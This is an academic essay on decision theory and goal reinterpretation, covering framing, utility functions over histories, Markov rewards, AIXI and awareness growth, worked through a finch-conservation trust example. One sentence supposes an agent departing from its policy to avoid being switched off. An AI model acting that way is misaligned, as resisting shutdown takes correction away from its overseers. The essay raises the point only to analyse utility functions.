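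The usual theory explains actions by beliefs and desires. *In Support of Persuasion* (Schick 2003) calls this "too thin" and adds a third element, how the agent sees or understands the situation. Schick's earlier book *Understanding Action* (1991) opens with a story from George Orwell, who had gone to Spain to shoot fascists. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell didn't fire. He wrote that a man in that state is "visibly a fellow-creature". Orwell still wanted to fight fascism and still knew which side the man was on, but on Schick's account he now saw him differently.

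This view fits some reinterpretations of goals better than the fact-learning view does. A trustee who once saw the aviary as a refuge may come to see it as a prison. She may have learned nothing new about the birds, and she may still want the finch to be safe.

Schick admits that he can't define this kind of seeing without circularity, because he thinks the concept is too basic. Buchak describes two further problems. First, if the same outcome can have different utilities under different descriptions, an agent violates the invariance principle. Bermúdez argues that this principle follows from expected utility theory, so giving it up means giving up the theory's usual axioms. Second, Schick's theory has no standard for assessing an agent's understandings. It can explain why the trustee now votes against breeding, but it can't settle whether "prison" or "refuge" is the better way to see the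 aviary. Broome would instead treat the two descriptions as different outcomes if it could be rational to prefer one to the other, but this requires knowing which preferences are rational.

### Whether it can be rational to care about descriptions

Bermúdez concluded in the book that Schick's theory could explain and predict choices but couldn't assess them. In *Rational framing effects* (2022), he argues that it is sometimes rational for preferences to depend on how a person describes, or frames, an outcome. Most decision theorists consider such dependence a clear mistake. In the best-known experiments, people respond differently to a treatment depending on whether they read about lives saved or lives lost, and they usually back down when told that the two descriptions are equivalent. Bermúdez is interested in people who know that the descriptions are equivalent and still evaluate them differently.

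Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be reasonable when several values are at stake. In his view, each way of framing the act brings out reasons that are hard to see from the other, and a rational person should consider all of them.

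The trustees could likewise think of breeding both as saving the finch from extinction and as putting the last finches in a cage. A trustee who used only one of these descriptions would miss something important. But a trustee can consider both descriptions without having a different preference under each. Suppose Agamemnon gives following Artemis a utility of 3, failing his people 2 and murdering his daughter 1. These utilities are consistent if we treat the three descriptions as three outcomes. But sacrificing his daughter is both following Artemis and murdering her, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two utilities he should use.

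Bermúdez's example of self-control is more promising. Someone at a party prefers another drink to a clear head in the morning, but she would rather resist temptation than have the drink. If she thinks of turning down the drink as resisting temptation, she can do so and still maximise her expected utility. Bermúdez cites an experiment in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Children told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited an average of 13 minutes, while those told to think of them as yummy and chewy waited 5 minutes.

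The experiment shows that descriptions affect what people do, but it doesn't show that they should. The person at the party would also have maximised her utility by drinking if she had thought only of the clear head, so we can't predict her choice without knowing which frame she will use. Bermúdez suggests that she may value resisting temptation because it is virtuous or a sign that she will resist next time. If so, a decision theorist can include the virtue or the sign in the outcome and explain her choice without frames. The same could be true of the trustee who sees the aviary as a prison, if she has noticed something about how the birds live there.

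### How much a utility function can hold

Expected utility theory doesn't limit how detailed an outcome can be. The two trustees who disagreed after the keeper's discovery had the same utilities for "tame survival", but they would have had different utilities for "tame survival with the wild song". A defender of the theory can say that the trustees' list of outcomes was too coarse, and that a fuller list would have revealed the difference from the beginning. Edelman and colleagues partly concede this when they claim that utility functions can't encode people's reasons "without impractically large state spaces".

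The outcome spaces do become large. If the trustees distinguished outcomes by twenty yes-or-no questions about the birds, they would have more than a million outcomes to score. But they could generate every score from a short rule that weights song and freedom, instead of scoring outcomes one at a time, and they could see their reasons in the rule. Size is therefore less of a problem for someone who computes utilities from evaluative features than for someone who stores a goal as a table.

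The alternatives also need much more development. A table in *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. With two probabilities and three utilities, the trustees can work out which plan to choose and how far the numbers would have to change before the other plan became the better choice. A values card or a picture of an ideal island would give them a better idea of their goal, but they would still need a way to weigh a likely aviary against a less likely wild population.

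The critics' best reply is that finding the utilities for such detailed outcomes already requires some understanding of the goal. Edelman and colleagues point out that an interviewer could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, so they have to choose which few to ask about. To learn whether someone values integrity, an interviewer might ask whether they would keep a promise under pressure or tell an unkind truth. An interviewer who had no idea what integrity was wouldn't know to ask these questions. Likewise, someone who wanted the trustees' utilities would need some understanding of what the trustees mean by preserving the finch before they knew to ask about song, fences and feeding, and not about the colour of the aviary door.

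## Whether a utility function can always be found, and what that shows

An observer who knew what the finch trustees would do in every situation could write down a utility function for them without understanding anything about finches. The observer would only have to score whole histories of observations and actions, instead of outcomes such as tame survival.

### A utility function for any behaviour

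A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action after any sequence of observations and actions so far. Take any policy π. For each complete history h, let

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to score 1. No history scores more than 1, so π maximises expected utility whatever the agent believes about the world. Any policy that has some chance of departing from π does worse.

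The utility function has to score the history as a whole. If it gave the agent a point for each correct action, and following π would soon get the agent switched off, the agent could collect more points by departing from π once to avoid this and then following it again.

The proof doesn't depend on what π is like, so it covers agents that learn and reinterpret their goals. Suppose the trustees would restore the habitat, switch to breeding if geneticists found two lineages, and spend everything on the forest after ten years on the island. U assigns 1 to the histories in which they do exactly that and 0 to the rest. U stays the same throughout, even though most people would say the trustees' aims had changed. Trustees who did the opposite at every point would have a utility function of the same form.

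Both sides accept this proof. Defenders of expected utility theory think it shows how general the theory is. They say the theory can represent people who keep promises, or who refuse to be the first to break an agreement, because a utility function over histories can depend on what the agent has done.

Critics reply that a description that fits all behaviour is empty. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about predictions of how advanced AI will behave. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) discusses his argument and notes that even a creature that just twitches is maximising some utility function. Bales traces the problem to the theory's two free variables, the probabilities and the utilities. If an observer may choose both to fit the behaviour, the observer cannot predict what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises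 expected utility.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a related objection to defining goals by behaviour. We usually think that an intelligent agent has a goal and has to work out how to achieve it, but if the goal is simply to follow the policy π, the agent has nothing to work out.

### Maurice and the description of outcomes

The axioms of expected utility theory do rule some agents out if someone fixes the list of outcomes first. Suppose the trustees choose the wilder plan among those with less than a 20% chance of extinction, and prefer any plan within that limit to any plan outside it. They will then prefer certain tame survival to a gamble with a 0.7 chance of wild survival and a 0.3 chance of extinction.

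Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the trustees' choice counts, and tame survival is certain if it doesn't. Choosing the gamble now gives a 0.35 chance of wild survival, a 0.5 chance of tame survival and a 0.15 chance of extinction. The extinction risk is within the limit, and the gamble offers a chance of wild survival, so the trustees reverse their preference. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and no utilities for the three outcomes can represent it. Bowling and colleagues show that goals like this, which maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another, can also violate continuity.

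U still fits what these trustees do, because they still have a policy and a history includes their own choices. A defender could get a similar result by replacing "tame survival" with more specific outcomes, such as "tame survival after refusing an excessive risk".

John Broome's example of Maurice, from the essay *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), shows the drawback of this. Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. Offered Rome or a holiday at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. But offered home or mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity.

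Maurice can answer that there are two ways of staying at home. Staying there when the alternative was Rome is merely restful, while staying there when the alternative was mountaineering is cowardly. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences form a consistent ranking:

| Outcome | A utility that fits |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

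This is a good defence of Maurice, but the same method works for anyone. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three pennies fewer. Its behaviour is still consistent if it values an apple at the third trade more than a carrot at the third trade, and likewise for the other two trades.

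To limit refinement, Broome says we should count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then succeeds if it is reasonable to mind being a coward, while the fruit trader's defence fails unless there is some reason to care about the time of the trade. Broome directs this at followers of Hume who think that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent. They need to know which outcomes count as the same before they can find an inconsistency, and Broome's way of deciding that uses judgements they reject, about which preferences are rational.

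Choices alone can't settle the matter either. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between the two ways of staying at home, because each one exists only when a particular alternative is available. One could ask him whether cowardice was on his mind, but that would use evidence other than his choices.

Broome's limit allows the finch trust's trustees to give different utilities to the survival of both lineages and the survival of the shore birds alone, because people might reasonably care about the difference. But suppose an observer explains the trustees' turn to the forest with a utility function that gives a standing forest no value for ten years and a great deal afterwards. The limit rules out this function unless the date itself gives the trustees a reason to care. If it doesn't, the observer would have to find a different explanation or admit that the trustees' utilities had changed.

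### When the score can't depend on the past

Another way to make the theory rule out more behaviour is to prevent the utility function from depending on the whole history. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo discusses someone who keeps travelling in a circle between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. If each move is meant to take them to a city they prefer, no utility function over cities can explain their route, but a utility function over whole journeys can.

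Researchers have studied this restriction in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. The reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all our goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of some reward.

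Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories of a fixed length, and proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task has two states and two actions, and requires the agent to take a different action in each state.

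The finch trust could face the same task. Suppose a warden alternates between a hill reserve and a shore reserve, and at each one either always puts out food or never does. The trust wants to compare fed birds with unfed ones, so it wants food at exactly one reserve and doesn't mind which. Let the reward be a for feeding in the hills, b for not feeding there, c for feeding on the shore and d for not feeding there. Over two days the policies earn:

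| Policy | Reward | Does the trust want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed only in the hills | a + d | Yes |
| Feed only on the shore | b + c | Yes |
| Feed at both | a + c | No |
| Feed at neither | b + d | No |

The two policies the trust wants earn a + b + c + d between them, and so do the two it doesn't want. So the wanted policies can't both earn more than the unwanted ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row.

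The difficulty disappears if the state includes what the warden did the day before. The trust can then reward feeding on the shore only when the hill birds went unfed. As in Maurice's case, a richer description of the situation makes the goal expressible.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward existed. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks in three broad classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve an attitude to risk.

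Bowling and colleagues work out what it takes for a Markov reward to suffice in general. If preferences between lotteries over histories obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises u. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to calculate it.

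A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Let t be a single step, made up of an observation and an action, and let A and B be two ways in which things could go on from there. Write t·A for t followed by A. In terms of u, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. An earlier step can therefore weaken or remove a preference between A and B, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with γ as its discount, represents them. Even the original four exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

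The warden's task breaks the fifth axiom, because having fed the hill birds reverses the trust's preference about feeding the shore birds. Reinterpreting a goal can also break the axiom. After a report that the island has one lineage of finch, the trustees would rather see a thriving wild population on the shore than a large flock in an aviary. After a report of two lineages, they would rather see the flock, if it contains both. A report they read years before can therefore reverse how they rank the same later observations. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can't represent this, but one that also depends on the report can. The fact-learning view similarly adds the right candidate utility function to the state.

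### AIXI with any continuous utility function

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen the range of goals that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can have. AIXI considers a vast class of possible environments, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events far enough into a history can change its utility only slightly.

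Every policy maximises some utility function, but a utility function that isn't continuous may have no policy that maximises it. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better.

Requiring continuity doesn't rule out any behaviour, though. The function U isn't continuous over endless histories, because an agent could follow π for a million steps and lose its whole score by departing at the next. But suppose the agent starts with a score of 1 and loses 2^(−t) if it first departs from π at step t. Late departures then barely lower the score, so this function is continuous, and π still gets the highest score. For any policy, there is a utility function that would make the generalised AIXI follow it.

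The designer also has to decide what an unfinished history is worth, because some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions partway through. Wyeth and Hutter imagine a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent collects it. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If the end is death, with no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing future as unknown and assuming the worst. The worst possible reward here is 1 per step, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3, and the agent should do that instead of playing safe.

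### What could restore content

One way to test whether a utility function explains an agent's behaviour is to check whether it is shorter than a direct description of that behaviour. U fails this test, because writing it down requires writing down the whole of π. But suppose the trustees choose a thousand times between certain tame survival and some chance of wild survival, and accept the gamble whenever the chance is above a half. A utility of 0.5 for tame survival then replaces a list of a thousand answers. By the same test, "always twitch" describes a robot that always twitches better than any account of what the robot wants.

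The test has to count the combined length of the beliefs and the utilities. Otherwise an observer could assign the trustees very simple utilities and explain each odd choice by an equally odd belief about the finches.

A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a discussion among people interested in AI safety, doubts that any restriction of this kind will work. Requiring the utility function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to concern only the present state of the world would exclude people who would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring it to make sense to humans would exclude an AI that extrapolated the values of an octopus, because the extrapolated values could be very alien to us.

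The objection about complexity is right if the test sets a fixed limit, but a complicated utility function can still be much shorter than a record of a lifetime of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that simplicity can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes, also matters less here, because the test is only whether beliefs and utilities summarise what an agent does. They can do that well even if they don't match what the agent really wants.

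This test is hard to pass when a goal changes only once. To explain why the trustees gave up breeding after visiting the aviary, the fact-learning view used two utility functions, a common scale for them, a starting probability and two probabilities of feeling delight. That is a lot to assume to explain one change of plan. The assumptions would be justified if the trust reconsidered its purpose every year and the same numbers kept fitting its actions.

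Predicting new choices is a stricter test, because an observer has to commit to the utilities in advance. Nobody can write down U without already knowing the choices it is supposed to predict. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. So when a function fitted in one environment also works in the next, that is evidence in its favour.

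For an agent that learns its goal, the observer also has to predict how the goal will change. An observer can do this for the aviary visit by using the fact-learning view, but one who had only the utilities of the three original outcomes could not predict what the trustees would do after the geneticists' report. Correct predictions would not show that expected utility theory was the best account, since Dietrich and List's model of salience can make predictions too.

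Bales thinks expected utility theory can be informative about future AI if we have grounds for restricting the utilities and probabilities. We might restrict the utilities by studying current systems, and the probabilities by assuming that they are fairly accurate. But he suggests that knowing what an AI is likely to want might then be more informative than the formula. He recommends using the theory alongside other models.

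Some people would restore content by treating utility as a real mental quantity that helps to cause an agent's choices. U is then false of the trustees, since none of them wants to follow π for its own sake. AI Impacts argues similarly, in reply to Shah, that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether someone can invent others that fit its behaviour. An agent that really wants apples but keeps paying to go round in a circle is failing by its own standards, so it has a reason to change. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the agent will pursue its goals coherently.

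Under realism, expected utility theory is a claim that could be wrong. It is true of a program that stores a utility function and uses it to choose. For people, we would need evidence of a utility function beyond the choices it is meant to explain, and their reports may be vague or mistaken. Realism also makes it harder to say that the trustees had one utility function all along. Before the geneticists' report, no trustee had thought about the shore birds surviving without the hill birds. An observer can assign that outcome a number afterwards, but a realist has to show that something in the trustees' minds already corresponded to it.

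## Whether all the possibilities can be listed in advance

The fact-learning view averages over states and candidate utility functions that the agent already has in mind, but the trustees' lists did not include a future in which only the shore birds survive. Two questions are therefore important: whether an agent could have had the full list from the start, and what it should do if it couldn't.

### Small worlds

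Savage didn't think anyone could list all the possibilities in advance. Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted: in a small world people can always look before they leap, but in a large world there are some bridges they can't cross until they come to them.

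Savage saw that an outcome in a small world can be a gamble in a larger one, because the small world leaves things out. In one of his examples, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep a thousand dollars. The simplest analysis treats the enjoyment he would get from each as certain. But how much Jones enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in the family falls ill.

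The statistician Glenn Shafer based a criticism on this. The trustees' utility of 0.5 for tame survival already included a guess about the birds' health. Suppose it averages 0.7 for a healthy flock and 0.1 for an inbred one, with the healthy flock twice as likely. If the trustees hear that another aviary's birds have become inbred and now consider the two equally likely, the utility of tame survival falls to 0.4, even though their desires haven't changed. The utility of the coarse outcome therefore depends on a belief, although Savage's theory is supposed to keep utilities and beliefs separate.

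The trustees could list the healthy and inbred flocks as separate outcomes. But a healthy flock might or might not breed without help, and children might or might not come to see it, so the new outcomes involve further gambles. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) concludes that people construct small worlds and the probabilities and preferences within them. On this view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the trustees to a gambler in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the analogy is convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. The analogy is weakest here because the rules of roulette list every result before the spin, while the trustees may discover later that what they listed as one outcome was really several.

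Economists are still working on how to make decisions when the list of possibilities is incomplete. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, cuts short the tree of future choices and events and replaces the missing outcomes with subjective evaluations. The trustees might stop at "some finches are alive in the wild in twenty years" and write down how good they expect that to be. This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but the number is a guess about value that the trustees may have to replace when they reach that point and can foresee more of what might follow.

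### Reverse Bayesianism

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that one had not conceived of before. Bayes' rule cannot add such a possibility, because it only removes possibilities that the evidence excludes and shares their probability among the rest.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, run this process backwards. They build states out of actions and outcomes, so that a state specifies what each action would lead to. The trustees have two plans and three outcomes, which makes nine conceivable states. They consider only four of these possible, and the other five, such as those in which captive breeding produces a wild population, get probability zero. The list can then change in three ways:

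- Someone discovers a new outcome. Karni and Vierø's example is syphilis, a consequence of sex that was new to Europeans after Columbus. A fourth outcome would give the trustees sixteen conceivable states.
- Someone discovers a new action. If the trustees realise that they could move the birds to another island, each of their nine states splits into three, one for each result of the move.
- Someone discovers that an action can have an effect they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

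Two axioms connect the old preferences with the new ones. The agent's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes must stay the same. And if two actions differ only in the old states, and lead to the same result in every new one, the discovery must not change which of them the agent prefers. Given these axioms and the usual ones, Karni and Vierø prove that the old outcomes keep their utilities and that, for any two old states s and s′,

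P_new(s) / P_new(s′) = P_old(s) / P_old(s′).

Adding new states reduces the probability of every old state by the same proportion. Suppose the trustees realise that a parasite might escape from the aviary and kill the island's other birds, and they assign the new states a total probability of 0.1. The probability that both plans would work falls from 0.54 to 0.486, and the probability that only breeding would work falls from 0.36 to 0.324, so the ratio between them is still three to two.

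The theorem doesn't determine the 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either, and that their theory is no worse off. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but for someone who has just discovered that the things their goal combined can occur separately, the probabilities and utilities of the new possibilities are most of what they wanted to know.

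Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theorem to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states. Karni and Vierø's framework can add outcomes but, as Dietrich (2018) notes in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, it can't divide an old outcome more finely. This limit matters more for the trust, because the geneticists divided "wild survival" in this way. Dietrich's own theory allows both changes, and lets utilities change as well as probabilities. When awareness changes, each outcome that stays on the list goes from utility u to au + b, where a is positive and a and b are the same for all of these outcomes. In the standard theory, this kind of rescaling doesn't change preferences.

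That rule barely constrains the trustees. Finer outcomes have replaced wild survival on the list. If tame survival still counts as one outcome, it and extinction are the only two left from the original list, and any two utilities can be rescaled to match any other two in the same order. So the rule requires only that the trustees still prefer tame survival to extinction, and it doesn't limit how much they value the shore birds.

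### Dividing the 0.6

Suppose the trustees don't yet know which birds restoration would help. They had given survival under restoration a probability of 0.6 and extinction 0.4. Now there are four possibilities: both lineages survive, only the hill birds do, only the shore birds do, or neither does. Reverse Bayesianism preserves the three-to-two ratio between the probabilities of survival and extinction, but the trustees have to decide which of the four possibilities count as survival and which as extinction.

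Let the survival of both lineages be worth 1, the survival of one 0.5, and extinction 0. The probabilities in each row below follow the rule under one reading of the old words. The rule permits many ways of dividing the remaining probability, and each row uses one of them.

| "The finch survives" | "The finch dies out" | Both / one / neither | Restoration's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lineage survives | Neither survives | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.40 |
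| Both survive | Neither survives | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Both survive | At least one is lost | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.70 |

Breeding is worth 0.45, so the trust should breed in the first row and restore the habitat in the other two. Even if everyone accepts the first reading, the decision depends on how they divide the 0.6. If they assign 0.5 to both lineages and 0.1 to exactly one, restoration scores 0.55, which is higher than breeding.

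The first reading best fits what the trustees meant when they gave the 0.6, because they were thinking of futures in which visitors go on seeing finches, and those include futures with only shore birds. But they may well decide that their purpose now requires both lineages. They had used "the finch survives" both for the event to which they gave 0.6 and for the outcome they wanted. The two would then differ, because the event includes two of the new failures, or partial failures, as well as the success.

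### The singer and the coin

The philosopher Anna Mahtani thinks that the rule fails for beliefs too. She considers Richard Bradley's version, which applies to propositions in general. In her example, from *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also assign a probability of 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

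If the ratios between all the old probabilities stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable. "The other tenant" must then have probability zero, so you have to be certain that the new possibility is false as soon as you think of it.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson had already restricted the rule in response to other counterexamples. On their version, the ratio of A's probability to B's must stay the same only if the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. It is irrelevant if the new possibilities exclude both A and B, or if supposing that one of the new possibilities is true leaves the ratio unchanged. "Another tenant is singing" excludes both Bob and the landlord, so their probabilities must stay equal. It doesn't exclude "a tenant", so the probability of "a tenant" can rise. If the other tenant gets 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each and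 "a tenant" rises to 0.6, which seems right.

Mahtani then describes a fair coin whose tails side, you believe, always shows a lion, so heads, tails and lion all get 0.5. You learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The restricted rule treats this case the same way as the flat. It requires heads and lion to stay equal, so if Stonehenge gets 0.2, they get 0.4 each and tails rises to 0.6. But a new engraving doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. Heads should stay at 0.5, and some of lion's probability should move to Stonehenge.

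The two cases have the same formal structure and need different answers, so Mahtani sees no prospect of a formal restriction that gets both right. (Steele and Stefánsson designed their rule for awareness that grows in one way at a time, and Mahtani allows that these cases, which split one old proposition while adding a rival to another, fall outside it. She also expects such cases to be extremely common.)

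The trustees could be in either position with the same original pair of numbers. If they based their 0.6 on the seed supply across the whole island, the discovery resembles the new engraving. The chance that some finches survive stays at 0.6, and they only have to divide it. If they based it on the one colony they knew, in the hills, the shore birds are more like another tenant. The hill birds' chance of surviving stays at 0.6, and if the shore birds have an independent chance of 0.5, the probability that at least one lineage survives rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

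Defenders of the rule could reply that "a tenant" expressed a different proposition before you thought of the second tenant, so there is no old ratio to preserve. But Mahtani warns that if every growth in awareness produces new propositions, the rule never applies. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, more usefully argues that an agent should first revise its awareness, which includes working out how its old propositions relate to the new ones, and only then extend its beliefs. For the trust, the first stage is choosing a row of the table, which can't be done with a rule about ratios.

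Mahtani's own explanation is that you had an attitude to the other tenant before you thought of him. You would be mildly surprised to learn that he exists if you were on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if Bob and the landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well. Mahtani attributes the difference to dispositions you already had. If those count as probabilities, ordinary Bayesian updating can often explain the change.

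One might say the same about value. Some trustees may have been disposed all along to mind losing the hill birds, and the report only brought this out, which would suit the fact-learning view. But a trustee's reaction might depend on whether they first heard of the birds from a photograph of a nest or as a line in a budget. A disposition that varies like this doesn't give the outcome a single utility. Mahtani, too, sets aside radically new concepts and transformative experiences.

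Recent work has loosened the rule without finding an agreed replacement. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew finds that arguments that agree on how to respond to new evidence disagree on how to respond to new possibilities. In Schipper (2025), an agent has several probability functions and acts on the one in which it has most confidence. It applies reverse Bayesianism to all of them, and to its confidence in them, and then picks again. Suppose the trustees have 51% confidence in a function that gives survival 0.6 and 49% in one that gives it 0.3. If the geneticists' report makes them more confident in the second function, an observer would see the ratio of survival to extinction change from 3:2 to 3:7 and would not guess that each function had kept its own ratios.

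### Leaving room for the unforeseen

An agent can also put "something I haven't thought of" on its list of possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a person who expects to become aware of more outcomes. The person assigns a probability to discovering an unknown outcome and a utility to the outcome itself, even though they can't describe it and it may not exist.

Suppose the trustees think that restoration, which interferes with a whole landscape, has a 10% chance of leading to something they can't now imagine, while breeding in a closed aviary has only a 2% chance. If the unknown outcome has utility v, restoration scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1v = 0.54 + 0.1v and breeding scores 0.98 × 0.45 + 0.02v = 0.441 + 0.02v. Restoration scores higher unless v is below about −1.24. To prefer breeding, the trustees would have to expect the typical surprise to be worse than extinction by more than the distance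 between extinction and wild survival. A catch-all outcome can therefore be useful, here by showing that caution about the unknown would have to be extreme to change the plan.

Many philosophers have thought catch-alls defective and concluded that Bayesianism needs amending. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the case against catch-alls fails. On her view, becoming aware of something is always a refinement, a gain in the ability to tell possibilities apart. A Bayesian who becomes aware of misty weather distinguishes it from the rest of "some other weather", without adding to the space of possibilities.

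This is a good answer for probabilities, since the probabilities of a proposition's parts must add up to the probability of the whole whenever an agent distinguishes them. But v is a rough average over every kind of surprise, and once the trustees know which surprise has occurred, they can learn little about its value from the average. The hill and shore lineages also fell under "wild survival", an outcome the trustees believed they understood, rather than under the catch-all.

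Unlisted possibilities are most dangerous to an agent that commits itself early. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an online essay, discusses advanced AI systems that bind themselves to a bargaining strategy before they have thought of everything relevant, such as another party's idea of fairness. The trust would run the same risk if it signed a fifty-year contract for the restoration. The value of keeping both plans open, 0.075, was calculated from two candidate goals that the trustees could name. Goals they can't name might make flexibility worth more, but the trustees can't calculate how much more.

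### Listing every computable hypothesis

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, seems to have no such problem, because its list contains every computable environment. It relies on a universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. The prior gives each program that could be generating the agent's observations a weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down gets about a thousandth of the weight. The hypothesis that the island had two lineages of finch would have had some probability before anyone went there, and the geneticists' report would have raised it.

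This also gives a new possibility a definite probability, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't. But no program can compute the universal prior exactly. A real agent can work through only some of the hypotheses, and when it reaches one it had never examined, its awareness has grown in every practical sense. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) raises an objection that applies even to the ideal. It argues that starting with a prior over a "Grand State Space", which describes every source of uncertainty, can't explain how anyone forms a prior in the first place. The universal prior addresses this by giving simpler hypotheses more probability, but which hypotheses are simple depends on the programming language, which somebody has to choose.

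The trustees could have a complete list of environments and still not have specified their goals. A program that reproduces everything they will ever see need not contain anything labelled "finch", so they would still need a map from its variables to the things they care about. They could instead score whole histories of observations, but then they would have to decide how to score a history in which the laboratory reports two lineages and the cameras show only shore birds, which is the question they started with.

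One could extend the idea and give every computable utility function a weight too. One of these functions gives the hill birds 37% of the value. By the same formula, a function that gives them exactly half would tend to get more weight, because "half" takes fewer bits to write. That preference for round numbers may be harmless in prediction, where observations soon outweigh it. The trustees have no comparable stream of observations about what hill birds are worth, so an arbitrary feature of the notation could determine the birds' share.

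### Uses that nobody can list

At the other extreme, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list in advance all the affordances, the things an object or situation lets an agent do. An old fishing net can keep cats away from nests, shade seedlings or hold a bank together after a storm, and someone with a new problem will find a new use for it. From the impossibility of such a list, they infer that algorithms can't handle affordances, that only organisms can take advantage of new ones, and that true artificial general intelligence is out of reach for AI in its current algorithmic form.

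Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, connects the argument to goals. Living things manufacture themselves, and Jaeger thinks this is why they can set their own goals and algorithms cannot.

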